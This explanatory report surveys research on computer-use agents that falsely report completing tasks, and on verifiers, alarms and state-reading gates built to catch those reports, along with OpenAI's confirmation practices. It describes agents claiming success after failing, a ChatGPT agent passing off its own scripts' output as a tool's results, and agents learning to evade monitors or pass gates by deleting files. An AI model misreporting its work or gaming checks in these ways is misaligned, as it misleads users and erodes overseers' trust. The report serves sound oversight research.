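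Weaker systems made fewer explicit claims, and some systems' claims were often wrong. Gemini 3.6 Flash succeeded in 15 attempts and falsely claimed success in 19, so more than half of its success claims were wrong. Claude Sonnet 5 made only one false claim, but it made no claim in 70 of its 75 attempts.

### Misjudging the result, or just stopping?

An agent that falsely reports success may have misjudged the result, or it may normally end its runs by reporting success, whatever the evidence. Chen and colleagues describe these two explanations in their May 2026 study of agents in simulated houses. Every run in the study is supposed to end with the agent reporting `success` or `fail`.

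Among the ten models examined closely, between 65% and 88% of the false success reports came when the agent had neither moved closer to the object it needed nor changed anything relevant to the task. The agent could be trying to end the run, or it could be misreading the camera image. Both would produce the same actions and the same final report, so a record of the agent's behaviour can't separate the two explanations.

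Some tasks only required the agent to check and report the state of something, such as whether a lamp was on. Claude Sonnet 4 reported correctly in 46% of these. This seems to favour misjudgement as the explanation, although an agent that picked "on" or "off" at random to end the run would also be right about half the time.

In a further experiment, Chen and colleagues told the agents after each action whether the object was out of reach and whether something had blocked their path, but not whether the task was complete. When Claude Sonnet 4 had this information, the share of its runs with a false report fell by 23 percentage points, and its average run grew from 6.8 steps to 10.8. The model had probably not detected some of its failed actions before, although the new signals may simply have prompted it to keep going.

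The extra work rarely led to a correct ending. Claude Sonnet 4's rate of completing the task and reporting it correctly rose by less than one percentage point, while more of its runs ended without a report. The same information reduced GPT-5.4's rate of false reports by only 3.6 points, from 54%. Either GPT-5.4 misjudged something the signals didn't cover, or its reports depended little on what it had observed.

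The study's design may also have produced some of the false reports. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that requiring a report could lead to errors that an agent with a plain stop command would never make. Offering both options in the same test would help show whether this happened. If most of the false success reports disappeared once the agent could stop without making a claim, it was probably making them just to end the run.

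Both explanations probably apply to computer-use agents. Someone who checks that a spreadsheet exists but never opens it can honestly believe the work is done, and an agent could make the same error. If an agent writes that it is going in circles and then calls `done`, the other explanation fits better.

### Mistake or deception?

A false report is deceptive if the agent has concluded that it failed and reports success to mislead the user. The runs by Kumar and colleagues contain no evidence of strategic deception, but this is only weak reassurance. The researchers didn't create a situation in which the agent would gain by lying, and they didn't study agents that try to evade monitoring.

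In the four most suspicious runs, the agent recognised that the task was impossible and still claimed success. Its deference to the gate explains the contradiction without any intent to mislead, but the user still gets a false report and would be wrong to assume that the agent hadn't recognised the problem.

The agent also had little to gain from lying. According to its instructions, graders check the real state of the computer and unsaved changes score zero, so a false claim couldn't earn it any points. If it failed a task that was possible, admitting the failure wouldn't have earned any either. Training that rewards only the final state, as Microsoft's mostly did, can likewise give an agent no reason to prefer an honest report to a false one.

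The remedy for false reports depends on whether they are mistakes or deliberate. Better evidence may help an agent that misjudges the result, but an agent trying to hide a failure could keep its runs short and leave phrases such as "not working" out of its notes. Kumar and colleagues therefore advise developers never to train an agent against the system that monitors it, since the agent could learn to avoid the warning signs without failing less often.

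## Can false completion reports be caught before the user relies on them?

Many false completion reports can be caught, but how many depends heavily on the method. The best results from 2026 come from separate verifiers that gather their own evidence about a run. One of them rejected about 80% of false completion reports. Asking a model to read the transcript, or asking the agent to reconsider before it stops, catches far fewer. However, the better verifiers also fail to certify between 12% and 40% of the tasks that the agent did complete.

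### Asking a model to read the transcript

The obvious way to check a completion claim is to show the record of the run to another language model. Advani tried this on 295 tau2-bench runs with five judges: GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Llama 3.3 70B, DeepSeek-R1 and o3-mini. Each judge worked under five conditions. In three, it read the whole conversation, the conversation without the agent's closing message, or only the customer's requests and the system's replies. In the other two, Advani prompted it to use a checklist or to go through the conversation turn by turn.

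Advani measured the judges by AUROC, which here is the probability that a judge rates a random false success as more suspicious than a random true success. A score of 0.5 is chance and 1.0 is perfect. The best combination, Sonnet 4.5 without the closing message, scored 0.640. Three judges also received the benchmark's task specification, which the agent never had, and Sonnet then scored 0.632.

Advani argues that confident language misled the judges. On a completion scale from 0 to 1, they rated runs with phrases such as "successfully" 0.27 to 0.36 higher than runs in which the agent admitted failure, whatever the actual outcome. This can only be part of the explanation, because removing the closing message raised Sonnet's score by just 0.064, and no judge scored above 0.605 when it saw none of the agent's words. The judges evidently also struggled to tell from the system's replies whether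 the database was right. All five judges are now old models, so current ones could score higher than 0.64.

### Counting words

Advani got better results with a much simpler method, a classifier trained on runs with known outcomes. It predicts false success only from how often words and two-word phrases appear in a run, giving more weight to those that are rare across all runs. On tasks that weren't in its training data, it scored about 0.83, and a neural network with 184 million parameters did no better. The classifier takes about a millisecond per run, compared with about four seconds for an LLM judge.

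A company could use such a classifier to choose which runs a person should review:

| Share of runs flagged | False successes caught | Flags that were right |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 51% | 72% |
| 10% | 72% | 50% |
| 20% | 89% | 31% |

About 7% of these runs were false successes, or about 70 in 1,000. A reviewer who checked the 100 most suspicious of those 1,000 runs would find about 50 of the 70. The best judge also flagged 10% of runs but caught only 13% of the false successes.

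The two sets of figures aren't directly comparable because the judge's published rates imply that nearly half the runs in its test were false successes, compared with 7% in the classifier's. At 7%, the judge would catch roughly 16% of false successes, and only about 11% of its flags would be right. The classifier would still do better, but its own figures probably overstate its performance on new tasks. They imply an AUROC of about 0.91, closer to its 0.94 when training and test runs shared tasks than to its 0.83 on unseen tasks.

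The classifier also transfers poorly. When Advani trained it on airline runs and tested it on retail runs, or the reverse, the best version scored 0.70. Adding 50 to 100 labelled examples of each outcome raised this to between 0.79 and 0.83, but someone has to establish what happened in those runs to label them. Advani also reports a score of 0.95 on AppWorld, but there the classifier separated false successes from admitted failures, which the agent's status field already does.

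### An alarm during the run

A classifier that reads a finished run can only warn the user afterwards. CURA, the alarm that Kumar and colleagues built for their desktop system, works while the agent is still running. After each step, it calculates six signals:

- how often the agent's recent notes contain phrases such as "not working"
- how many tokens the model produced
- how unusual the step was in duration, length and effect on the screen, compared with similar steps in successful runs
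- how much the new screen differs from what a predictor trained on successful runs expected
- how varied the screens visited so far have been
- how much the current screen differs from earlier ones

CURA puts the signals on a common scale, with higher values meaning more risk, and adds them to get *S*ₜ, the risk score for step *t*. It then updates a running sum that starts at zero:

*W*ₜ = max(0, *W*ₜ₋₁ + *S*ₜ − *k*), with *k* = 0.5

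The alarm goes off when a running sum of risk scores reaches a threshold. Each step adds its score minus *k*, but the sum can't go below zero. If *k* is 0.5 and three steps have scores of 0.2, 2.5 and 3.0 (invented numbers), the sum goes from 0 to 2.0 to 4.5. Subtracting *k* lowers the sum during ordinary steps, so the effect of a single odd step soon fades. The floor at zero prevents a long smooth start from offsetting trouble later.

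Kumar and colleagues set the threshold using only held-out successful runs. They choose a limit on the false-alarm rate, such as 10%, and test thresholds on these runs from the highest down. They keep the lowest threshold for which they can still show, with 95% confidence, that the false-alarm rate stays within the limit. This guarantee doesn't cover missed failures, and it applies only to runs like those used to set the threshold. The false-alarm rate tripled when a stronger model did the planning.

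With the 10% limit, the alarm went off in 42.3% of failed runs (about 30) and 6.6% of successful ones (about 19), so roughly six alarms in ten were in failed runs. In the failures it caught, the alarm came a median of 31 steps before the end. Those 30 failures may include some of the seven in which the agent never claimed success. If they include all seven, the alarm caught only 23 of the 64 false successes (36%).

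Much of the alarm's information comes from the length of the run. Ranking finished runs by total output tokens alone gave an AUROC of 0.802. A fuller combination of signals scored 0.828, which wasn't a statistically significant improvement. CURA's lead is clearer during the run. With the 10% limit, it caught 41% of the 71 failures in held-out tests, compared with 34% for an alarm based on tokens alone, a difference of only about five runs.

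CURA is weakest on quick, confident mistakes. It caught 61% of failures on tasks that involved several applications, 22% on browser tasks, and none in the media player or the document editor. An agent that submits a form, sees a false "Saved" notice and stops would show hardly any of the signs the alarm detects.

Stopping every run at the alarm would have cut the system's success rate from 80.3% to 72.3%, so Kumar and colleagues tried having Claude Opus 5 intervene instead. They reran 70 of the failed tasks with a more sensitive alarm threshold. When the alarm went off, Opus 5 received the task, the plan, the recent steps and the screen, then gave the agent a short correction or ordered a new plan. Opus 5 intervened on 38 tasks, and 23 of the 70 reruns succeeded. Using Opus 5 as the planner for all 70 tasks also produced 23 successes.

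Some of these recoveries are probably luck, because a task that failed once may succeed on a second try. The researchers estimate that rerunning alone could explain about 13 of the changes. The alarm also went off in 46 runs that had originally succeeded, and eight of those tasks failed when rerun with the supervisor. Overall, completed tasks rose from 290 to 305 out of 361.

### A second opinion before the agent may stop

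Other systems check the work when the agent tries to finish. *CANDID* does this for small models run on local hardware. When the agent proposes "done", the software generates four more suggestions with the same model, screen and history. The run ends only if every valid suggestion is also "done".

*CANDID* compares this unanimous vote with a verifier modelled on the completion check by Han and colleagues, in which the agent's own model reviews each "done". Both methods ran with Qwen3-VL-30B-A3B on OSWorld. The vote rejected "done" in only 36 of 137 failing runs (26.3%), and the verifier rejected it in 17 of 112 (15.2%).

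An accepted "done" was therefore barely more likely to be true than an unchecked one. The success rate was 49% among all runs that reached the vote and 57% among those it accepted. For the verifier, the rates were 51% and 54%. These rates are based on how each run finally ended, so they leave out any benefit from rejections that led the agent to finish the task properly.

After the verifier rejected "done", the agent proposed it again 73.4% of the time. With another small model, OpenCUA-7B, the unanimous vote cut false successes from an average of 241 to 172 across the 361 tasks, while runs that used up all their steps rose from 19 to 65. This is still better for the user, who gets fewer false reports. With Qwen3-VL-30B-A3B, however, the complete *CANDID* system had slightly more false successes than the unmodified agent, 105 compared with 97. *CANDID* also helps agents escape repetitive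 loops, and some that escaped went on to finish wrongly.

Larger models don't remove the problem. Even with the original check by Han and colleagues, most failed runs still ended with a false report of completion. The check can also reduce the number of tasks completed. With a limit of 50 steps, Gemini 3 Flash completed 63.1% of OSWorld tasks with the check and 66.0% without it. With 100 steps, the check helped slightly, and on a Windows benchmark it raised the success rate from 51.3% to 60.4%.

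The weakness of these gates is that they ask the same model the same question, mostly with the same evidence. If the screen shows "Saved" but nothing has reached the server, five votes are no better than one. Han and colleagues acknowledge a related limit in their own check. When a requirement concerns something that isn't visible, the check has to rely on a visible substitute.

### A verifier built for recordings

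A verifier can do much better than Advani's judges even if it only has a recording. Rosset, Sharma and colleagues (2026), in *The Art of Building Verifiers for Computer Use Agents*, describe one that Microsoft Research developed with the browser company Browserbase. Their Universal Verifier uses a language model in several separate stages:

1. It writes a list of success criteria from the task alone, before it sees what the agent did.
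2. It rates every screenshot for relevance to each criterion and keeps the most relevant ones for each.
3. It scores the criteria with and without the screenshots, which exposes claims that the screenshots don't support. Where the two conflict, the screenshots override the agent's account.
4. It looks for unrequested side effects, such as an extra item in the cart, and then decides whether a reasonable user would consider the task done.

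The researchers compared the verifier's verdicts with human labels on two sets of runs by Fara-7B, a small Microsoft agent. On the 140 runs used to develop it, the verifier passed 1% of the failures. On the 106 runs labelled by outside reviewers, which are a fairer test, it passed 8% of the failures, compared with 40% for WebJudge and 60% for an older judge from the WebVoyager benchmark. It also rejected just under a third of the real successes in both sets.

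Some of this improvement comes from a newer model. The Universal Verifier runs on GPT-5.2, while the other two judges originally used o4-mini and GPT-4o. When Rosset and colleagues ran those judges on GPT-5.2, their error rates on the outside set dropped to 26% and 28%. Both rates are still more than three times the Universal Verifier's, so its design matters too.

A verifier that rarely passes failed runs can still be wrong about a large share of the runs it passes if the agent usually fails. Fara-7B succeeded in only about 17 of the 106 runs. The published rates imply that the verifier passed about 19 runs, of which only about 12 were real successes. A pass would be much more reliable for an agent that succeeds more often.

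The human labels also contain errors. After reading the verifier's reasoning, the outside reviewers changed 16.6% of their verdicts, nearly always from success to failure, because the verifier had found a problem they had missed. But neither the reviewers nor the verifier could see the websites' databases, so both could have accepted a false confirmation page as proof of success.

### Checks that read the real state

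A check that reads the file, setting or database directly returns the same result however confident the agent's message is. Asking a second model to review the same record is different in kind, because it only adds another guess from the evidence the agent had.

*Agentic Reward Modeling* (2026) includes an example from OSWorld in which a user wanted no more notifications and the agent reported that it had turned on "Do Not Disturb". The screenshots were inconclusive. A second agent, working as the verifier, noticed a notification still on the desktop, opened the system menu and found that the mode was off.

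In *Bounded Loops*, Bhardwaj, Singh and Bhardwaj (2026) turn this idea into a general rule for agents. Many agent frameworks end a step when the agent's output says it is finished. Under the new rule, only a "gate" that the agent has no permission to change can decide that a step is finished. The gate records its verdict in a log that shows any later tampering. Because the program ignores the agent's claim when deciding completion, the researchers can prove that no message from the agent can make a task count as done.

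For computer-use agents, the strongest results for this approach come from *VeriCUA* (Sun, Yu and colleagues, 2026), a project by Google and the University of Hong Kong. After the agent stops, a verifier explores the machine to learn where the application stores its data. It then lists the task's requirements and chooses a way to check each one, such as reading a file, querying a database or looking at the screen. The verifier can't change anything on the machine.

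The verifier can use the agent's final message to decide where to look, but not as proof that a requirement has been met. It needs at least one reading of stored data to confirm that a requirement is met, and two separate checks that agree to declare it unmet. If the evidence is inconclusive, the verifier gives no verdict, which the table below counts as a rejection. The LLM judge in the comparison was given only the task and the final screenshot.

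| Test | Failed runs passed by the LLM judge | Failed runs passed by VeriCUA | Real successes passed by VeriCUA |
|---|---|---|---|
| AndroidWorld (phone apps) | 15.4% | 7.7% | 87.9% |
| OSWorld (desktop tasks) | 27.9% | 13.9% | 71.3% |
| ScienceBoard (scientific software) | 24.8% | 5.4% | 60.0% |

VeriCUA rejected about 80% of the agent's false completion reports across these tests. In one case, the agent recorded three clips when the user had asked for one video. The LLM judge and an automatically written script both passed the run, but the phone's media store showed the extra clips. The OSWorld error rate may be too high, because Sun and colleagues attribute about 18 of the 28 wrong passes to mistakes in the benchmark's checks.

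Reading stored data mainly let the verifier reach a verdict on more runs. On AndroidWorld, it reached a verdict on 45% of runs when it could only use the screen and 82% when it could also read files and databases. It wrongly passed 3 of the 41 failed runs in each case.

This kind of verification takes time and, above all, access. One pass on AndroidWorld took about 100 seconds, and the verifier had full administrator rights on the simulated phone. A shop won't give a customer's software that kind of access to its order database. When Sun and colleagues gave the verifier only recordings of WebArena runs, it lost most of its advantage over simpler judges, with an accuracy of 82.7% compared with 81.3% for the best of them.

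### When the check repeats the agent's mistake

Even direct access to the state doesn't help if the verifier misunderstands the task in the same way as the agent. Yang, Jian and colleagues (2026), in *StateAct*, tested this on the long tasks of OSWorld 2.0. When their agent, built on Claude Opus 4.8, tries to finish, a separate gate receives only the user's instruction and access to the machine, not the agent's plan, history or explanation. The gate must find and inspect the requested file or record, and it can send the agent back up to three times.

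The gate is good at finding results that are missing, unsaved or in the wrong place. In one run, the agent had to import 14 events into a calendar. A copy in the Downloads folder contained all 14, but the gate found only eight in the calendar. Without the gate, the success rate dropped from 26.9% to 23.1%, a difference of about four tasks.

However, the gate's approval was of little use as a final verdict, because it passed 68 of the 76 imperfect runs that reached it. The success rates for the last three checks in the table are calculated from published figures.

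| Check | Failed runs it passed | Successes it rejected | Success rate of all runs checked | Success rate of runs it passed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unanimous vote (*CANDID*) | 74% | 0% | 49% | 57% |
| Universal Verifier (Rosset and colleagues), outside set | 8% | 31% | 16% | 62% |
| VeriCUA (Sun and colleagues), OSWorld | 14% | 29% | 44% | 80% |
| StateAct gate (Yang and colleagues) | 89% | 3% | 28% | 29% |

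The tasks and agents differ, so this isn't a ranking. OSWorld 2.0 is also unusually strict, because one missed checkpoint makes a long run imperfect. But Yang and colleagues found a more basic reason for the gate's result. Of the 79 imperfect runs in the whole test, 38 failed mainly because the agent used a wrong value or misread the instruction. If the gate reads the same source and interprets it the same way, it reaches the same wrong answer. The researchers judged that a check for missing or misplaced results should have caught only 14 of the wrong passes.

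The gate caught some wrong values. In one run, it worked out the status of 40 sales leads again and rejected one status that the agent had taken from an outdated record. Repeating the work can correct a careless mistake more easily than a misunderstanding that both models share.

Someone who knows the right answer can catch false reports by writing a check in advance, as benchmark designers do. *OpenComputer* (2026) makes this easier by giving each application a program that outputs the application's contents, settings and history in a fixed format. Prewritten checks work for a company that repeats the same task many times, but a user with a one-off request has none.

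In *Veritas* (2026), software writes a check from the task and the starting state, without access to the correct answer. On tau2-bench, the check then receives the agent's messages and the database before and after the run. The software also receives the task author's statement of what the task is meant to test, which an ordinary user wouldn't supply.

### When the check is faulty

The proof by Bhardwaj and colleagues guarantees only that a gate approved the work, and the gate may be wrong. They therefore tested the gates in their own catalogue and found 47 that could approve work even when the thing they were meant to check was missing. For example, if a check only looks for errors in a file, an agent can pass it by deleting the file. One gate meant to catch invented legal citations searched only for the kinds of citation in its reference list, so it never examined an invented case from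 a series of law reports that wasn't on the list. All 47 were in code that had already been reviewed and released.

A check can also miss a false report if it relies on a value the agent supplies. Suppose a check looks up whatever confirmation number the agent reports. An agent that made no new booking would pass if it reported the number of last month's booking. The check should instead look for a new booking with the name and dates the user asked for.

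After repairing the gates, Bhardwaj and colleagues tested them on 209 deliberately damaged results, and the gates accepted none. But the researchers had used the same kinds of damage to find the gates' faults. When they introduced new kinds, the gates accepted 23.3% of the damaged results. A perfect score on known kinds of error is therefore weak evidence that a check will catch new ones.

*Task-State Governance* (2026) sets two requirements that guard against some of these faults. The verifier must have evidence that the agent made the change, so that an old booking can't pass as a new one. It must also confirm that protected fields still have their original values. But both checks rely on fresh screenshots rather than stored data.

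Some requirements, such as whether a letter is polite, are hard to check with a fixed rule. Bhardwaj and colleagues would let an LLM judge assess these, but only alongside a fixed check, and both must approve the work. Adding the judge can't let through bad work that the fixed check would have stopped, although it may reject some good work. For example, if an agent persuades the judge to approve a failed booking, the booking must still pass the fixed check on the database.

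## How did Operator and ChatGPT agent confirm outcomes, and what do their successors do?

OpenAI's browser agents usually ask for approval before they buy or send something, but OpenAI's documentation describes little evidence that the purchase or message went through. Operator and ChatGPT agent are no longer available. Their replacement, the cloud browser in ChatGPT Work, still asks for approval first, and OpenAI tells users to check the result themselves.

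In a confirmation prompt, the agent asks the user to approve a consequential action before taking it, so the user can stop a mistake such as a booking for the wrong date. The prompt can't show whether the booking exists, because the agent hasn't submitted it yet. If the user approves the right booking and the agent then reports "I have booked your room", that message is still the user's only evidence that the hotel recorded it.

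### How Operator asked first

OpenAI released Operator in January 2025 as a research preview. According to the *Operator System Card* (2025), OpenAI sorted tasks and actions by how much harm they could do and how easily someone could undo it. Operator could search for shoes on its own, for example, but it was supposed to ask before buying them, sending an email, or deleting a calendar event. OpenAI ruled out some tasks, such as buying shares. In a test on synthetic examples, Operator refused 94% of the high-risk tasks it was supposed to refuse.

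In one of OpenAI's examples, a user asks Operator to delete every email under a Gmail label. Operator selects the emails, reports that it has selected all of them, and asks whether to proceed. If that claim is wrong, a user who says yes approves something different from what they intended. The user could easily check the claim in OpenAI's screenshot, where only two emails are selected, but most people would probably trust it if there were several hundred.

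Operator also had a "watch mode" for sites where mistakes could do more damage, such as email services. In this mode, Operator paused when the user became inactive or left the page, and the user could resume the task on returning. Unlike a confirmation prompt, watch mode could also help at the end of a task, because the user might notice an error message that the agent had missed, although a false "Saved" notice would still mislead both of them.

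### What Operator's figures measure

Before adding safeguards, OpenAI ran the model on 100 prompts that resembled expected uses, such as purchases and managing email. The model made 13 errors that caused some nuisance. A user could have undone eight of them within a few minutes. The other five were hard to reverse or possibly severe:

- an email sent to the wrong person
- two cases of email labels removed in bulk
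- a reminder to take medication, set for the wrong date
- the wrong item in a food delivery order

In all five cases, the agent did something the user didn't want, which is a different problem from false success. OpenAI defined a model mistake as a harmful action that goes against the user's intent, so it's unclear whether an order that silently failed would have counted.

OpenAI then tested the model with its safeguards on 607 tasks in 20 categories of risky action. On average, the model asked for confirmation in 92% of the cases that required it. OpenAI estimates that confirmations reduced the risk from mistakes by about 90%.

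That estimate looks optimistic. If the prompt never appears in 8% of cases, users would have to catch about 98% of the mistakes in the remaining cases to reach 90%, assuming mistakes are spread evenly and are equally serious. Some mistakes are easy to catch, such as the wrong recipient on an email, but people could more easily overlook others, such as a wrong date on a medication reminder. OpenAI doesn't explain how it arrived at the 90% or report how often users spotted an error when asked.

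None of these figures measures whether Operator's closing messages were true. An agent could ask for approval every time it should and still claim to have placed orders that never went through.

Two other findings in the system card suggest that Operator's reports could be wrong even when it had reached the right page. In one test, it had to find a virus's genome in a public archive and report the first 60 letters. It reached the page in all ten attempts but misread or miscounted the letters each time. It also made mistakes with access keys and Bitcoin addresses because it nearly always read them off the screen instead of copying and pasting them. Many booking references are also random-looking strings, so Operator could have booked a room correctly and given the user a reference that didn't work.

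### Did later models ask more reliably?

In May 2025, OpenAI replaced Operator's GPT-4o-based model with one based on o3, a reasoning model. In an addendum to the o3 system card, OpenAI (2025) reported that the new version asked for confirmation in 94% of the cases that required it, up from 92%, and before every financial transaction in the test set.

ChatGPT agent followed in July. It combined Operator's browser with a research tool and a terminal for running code. OpenAI's *ChatGPT Agent System Card* (2025) includes new scores for both versions of Operator:

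| Product | Confirmation rate, original report | Confirmation rate, July 2025 report |
|---|---|---|
| Operator with GPT-4o | 92% | 90.8% |
| Operator with o3 | 94% | 92.1% |
| ChatGPT agent | n/a | 91.0% |

The two scores for the o3 version differ by about as much as the improvement OpenAI had reported for it, so the table is little evidence of either improvement or decline. OpenAI also says that 91.0% is an underestimate, because the test wrongly counted many confirmations as missing.

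ChatGPT agent did better on the most serious actions. It asked for approval before 100% of financial transactions and changes to sharing permissions, and before 99.9% of high-stakes messages. This gave users an indirect way to spot some false claims. If the agent reported a purchase but had never asked for approval, the user had good reason to doubt it. Approval didn't confirm that a purchase went through, however, because the shop could still reject the payment.

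### What ChatGPT agent gave the user at the end

ChatGPT agent narrated its work on screen, and users could interrupt it or ask for a progress summary. Users who stopped a task early received partial results. When the agent finished, it sent a notification to the user's phone, according to OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT agent* (2025).

The June 2026 edition of the help page, OpenAI's *ChatGPT agent*, adds that the agent's output included "source links or screenshots". The chat, the browsing history and the screenshots stayed in the user's conversation history until the user deleted them. Each item is evidence of something slightly different:

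| What the user received | What it could show |
|---|---|
| Phone notification | The run had ended |
| Written result | What the agent reported |
| Source link | The page the agent had used, if the user could open it |
| Screenshot | What a page displayed at one moment |
| Saved history | Where the agent had been and what it had seen |

A screenshot of an order page was probably the best of these for checking a purchase. But OpenAI offered links or screenshots, so a user might not have received a screenshot, and OpenAI didn't promise that any screenshot would be taken after the final click. Even one taken after that click could show a false confirmation, like those on the test sites of Yin and colleagues.

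The history also lacked screenshots of anything the user did while controlling the browser. When a site required a login, the agent paused and asked the user to take over, and ChatGPT stopped taking screenshots to protect passwords. When the user handed the browser back, the agent tried to continue from where it had stopped, but sometimes it had to set up the run again or ask the user for more help. If the user had also made the payment by hand, the history contained no picture of that step, and the user was better placed than the agent to know whether the payment had gone through.

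At launch, OpenAI warned that slides in ChatGPT's viewer sometimes differed from the exported PowerPoint file. A user could therefore approve a presentation in the viewer and then send colleagues a file that looked different.

Users of ChatGPT agent could see more of what it did than companies auditing it could. According to *ChatGPT Agent*, an entry in the AI Agent Index, a catalogue hosted at MIT, users could switch between a log of the agent's reasoning and actions and a view of its desktop. The compliance logs available to companies contained the conversation but not the individual actions. For example, an auditor could read the agent's claim that it had submitted an expenses form, but couldn't tell from the log whether it had clicked Submit.

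### Did OpenAI test for false completion claims?

The ChatGPT agent system card reports three tests in its part on mistakes. Two measure how often the agent asked for confirmation, and the third checks whether it accidentally shared sensitive data, which it didn't do in any of eight tasks. None of the tests compares the agent's final message with the end state.

The tests for hallucination, in which a model states something false as if it were true, don't measure false claims of task completion. One test, SimpleQA, has about 4,000 factual questions with short answers, and ChatGPT agent answered 7.9% of them wrongly. The other, PersonQA, covers facts about people, and the agent answered 4.3% wrongly. An agent could answer every question in both tests correctly and still report that it had sent a form when it hadn't. AI Agent Index also doesn't include false completion claims among the risks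 it lists OpenAI as having evaluated.

OpenAI published one result that depends on the agent's judgement of its own work. On Humanity's Last Exam, a set of expert-level questions, ChatGPT agent scored 41.6%. When OpenAI let it try each question up to eight times and kept the answer in which it reported the most confidence, the score rose to 44.4%. The agent's confidence was therefore somewhat useful for picking exam answers, but the result doesn't show that the agent could tell whether a website had accepted an order.

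An outside tester, the biosecurity organisation SecureBio, found a false report by ChatGPT agent. SecureBio had asked the agent to generate protein sequences with a specialised design tool. The agent couldn't install or run the tool, so it wrote its own scripts instead and presented their output as the tool's results. OpenAI notes that o3 had done the same after similar failures.

This is a single case, in a version of the agent that OpenAI had trained not to refuse requests, so it doesn't show how often ordinary users received false reports. It is still more troubling than a click that didn't register, because the agent wrote a replacement for the tool and so had presumably noticed that the tool didn't work. That makes an honest misreading of the screen a poor explanation. SecureBio's account doesn't include the agent's reasoning, which might have shown whether the agent meant to mislead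 anyone or lost track of where the results came from.

### From ChatGPT agent to the cloud browser

OpenAI merged Operator into ChatGPT agent and closed the Operator website, then later withdrew ChatGPT agent too. The September 2026 edition of OpenAI's help page *ChatGPT agent* directs users to ChatGPT Work for long tasks and to the cloud browser for tasks on websites.

OpenAI launched ChatGPT Work on 9 July 2026. *ChatGPT is now a partner for your most ambitious work* (OpenAI, 2026) describes an agent that works across a user's apps and files and can keep working on a project for hours. According to OpenAI's product page, *ChatGPT Work*, the agent ran on GPT-5.6 at first and on GPT-6 by November.

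The cloud browser runs on a remote computer. At launch it could open only public pages and couldn't sign in or pay, so any claim that it had paid for something would have been false. It could still request quotes through public forms, and a report that it had done so could have been false. The July edition of OpenAI's help page, *Using cloud browser in ChatGPT*, also says the browser should stop at a step it can't perform and give the user the page to review, which would be an honest failure.

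On 25 August, OpenAI added support for sites that require a login. Its documentation had ruled this out shortly before, as the technology site Notebookcheck pointed out. The November edition of that documentation, *Using cloud browser in ChatGPT*, suggests tasks such as reconciling invoices and updating records in accounting software. A false report about those tasks could do much more harm than a false report about a request for a quote.

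### What the cloud browser asks beforehand

The cloud browser should ask for approval in the chat before any action that is hard to reverse or creates a financial, legal or other real-world commitment, such as confirming a booking or making a payment. The July edition tells users what to check at that point:

- the website and the intended recipient
- the item, service, date or reservation details
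- any change to a price or an account
- the action ChatGPT proposes to take

Even if a user lets ChatGPT open every website without asking, which OpenAI advises against, it should still ask before making a purchase. On the web and on phones, people using ChatGPT Work by voice have to approve actions on the screen because it doesn't accept spoken approval.

ChatGPT Work also has Auto-review, in which another model examines important actions in connected tools before they happen. Its stated purpose is to help prevent unauthorised sharing of sensitive information. Like a confirmation prompt, it runs before the action, so it cannot establish whether the action worked.

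OpenAI's system card for the newer GPT-5.6 has a section on user confirmations during computer use. According to a summary by the vendor Tabbit, the GPT-5.6 Sol version scored 98% for financial transactions, 99% for high-risk messages and 93% for confirmations in general. These figures are second-hand, and the test may have changed since 2025, so they don't show that the model asks about payments less reliably than ChatGPT agent did.

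### What it shows afterwards

The written response and the result appear in the chat. The November edition tells users to check "the result and its sources before relying on it." It doesn't describe a receipt, a saved order record or any other proof that the website accepted the action. The general help page, OpenAI's *ChatGPT Work and Codex*, also asks users to review the result.

Users of the cloud browser may depend more on the final report than Operator's users did. Operator's watch mode stopped work on email sites when the user left, but the cloud browser can continue after the user closes the conversation or turns off their computer. It pauses only when it needs information, a login or approval. Someone who approves a payment from a phone and then puts the phone away won't see what the website displays next.

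The July edition also lists two known problems that could make a finished task look unfinished. On iPhones, a task could appear paused after the user had approved an action. The final screenshot was also sometimes blank even though the task was complete. OpenAI advised users to review the linked source or result before trying again. A user who skipped that check could, for example, send the same enquiry twice. The November edition no longer lists either problem.

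An animation in OpenAI's *Getting started with ChatGPT Work* gives the clearest example of an agent asking for approval before it acts and reporting the result afterwards. ChatGPT reviews 12 emails, suggests mailing lists to leave and, after the user approves, displays confirmations that it has unsubscribed the user. Everything in the animation is fictional, and ChatGPT works through a connection to Gmail rather than a browser. With a real mailing list, the user would learn whether the request had worked by seeing whether the emails stopped.

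The user can sometimes look at the same page as the agent. According to OpenAI's *Using the built-in browser in the ChatGPT desktop app*, the user and ChatGPT can both see what is open in that browser. With the cloud browser, a user can ask for a link to take control and then look at the page where the agent stopped. Seeing the agent's evidence is better than relying on its summary, but neither the user nor the agent sees the website's database.

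ChatGPT could also collect more evidence itself. Willison (2026), in *Understanding ChatGPT Work*, found that its cloud version can fill in forms, take screenshots and run code that extracts text from a page. It could in principle reopen an order page after a purchase and check the order's status, but OpenAI doesn't promise this in its help pages for the cloud browser. OpenAI's *Using your computer and browser*, which covers ChatGPT's other ways of operating a computer, explains how to grant and remove access but doesn't describe any evidence provided after an action.

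Companies have gained more than individual users have. OpenAI says the compliance tool for ChatGPT Work gives companies access to the agent's actions as well as its conversations. An auditor should now be able to find false reports of completion where the agent never attempted the final step. But if the agent clicked Submit and the website failed to process the form, the log of its actions could look the same as it would after a success.

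### Early experience with the cloud browser

In *Hands-On with ChatGPT Work’s New Cloud Browser Feature*, Voorhees (2026) describes trying the browser the day after it gained support for logins. It didn't work at all in Safari on a Mac. Some websites blocked the login. On others, ChatGPT asked Voorhees to take over, but the controls froze or the login panel didn't appear. It worked better on an iPhone, where the agent signed in to a simple site and, after Voorhees solved a CAPTCHA by hand, retrieved data from Apple's affiliate dashboard.

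The failures Voorhees describes were obvious because the work stopped at the login. However, Voorhees used the browser to look up data and didn't report trying a purchase or a form. A failure is harder for a user to notice when the task gets past the login, reaches the last page and ends with a confident message.

### Stricter advice for developers

Some makers ask developers to do the kind of checking that OpenAI leaves to users of the cloud browser. Anthropic suggests taking a screenshot after every step, but this still relies on the model to judge what the screenshot shows. Browser Use, and OpenAI in its own tutorial, advise developers to check evidence from outside the agent, such as the stored order or the saved file. A product built that way could show its user that evidence along with the agent's message, if the developer had access to the destination system.

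## What can a user check without relying on the agent?

The best way to check a purchase or booking is usually for the user to personally open their account with the shop, hotel or airline and look at the order. Emails, card charges and booking references help, but each is weaker evidence than it seems. New payment systems can link a purchase to what the user approved, but they don't determine who bears the loss when something goes wrong. Studies show that people often miss an agent's mistakes even when looking for them.

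### What each record proves

An order page comes from the merchant's system and shows the items, price, delivery address and current status. The merchant may still cancel the order, and if the agent checked out as a guest, there may be no account page.

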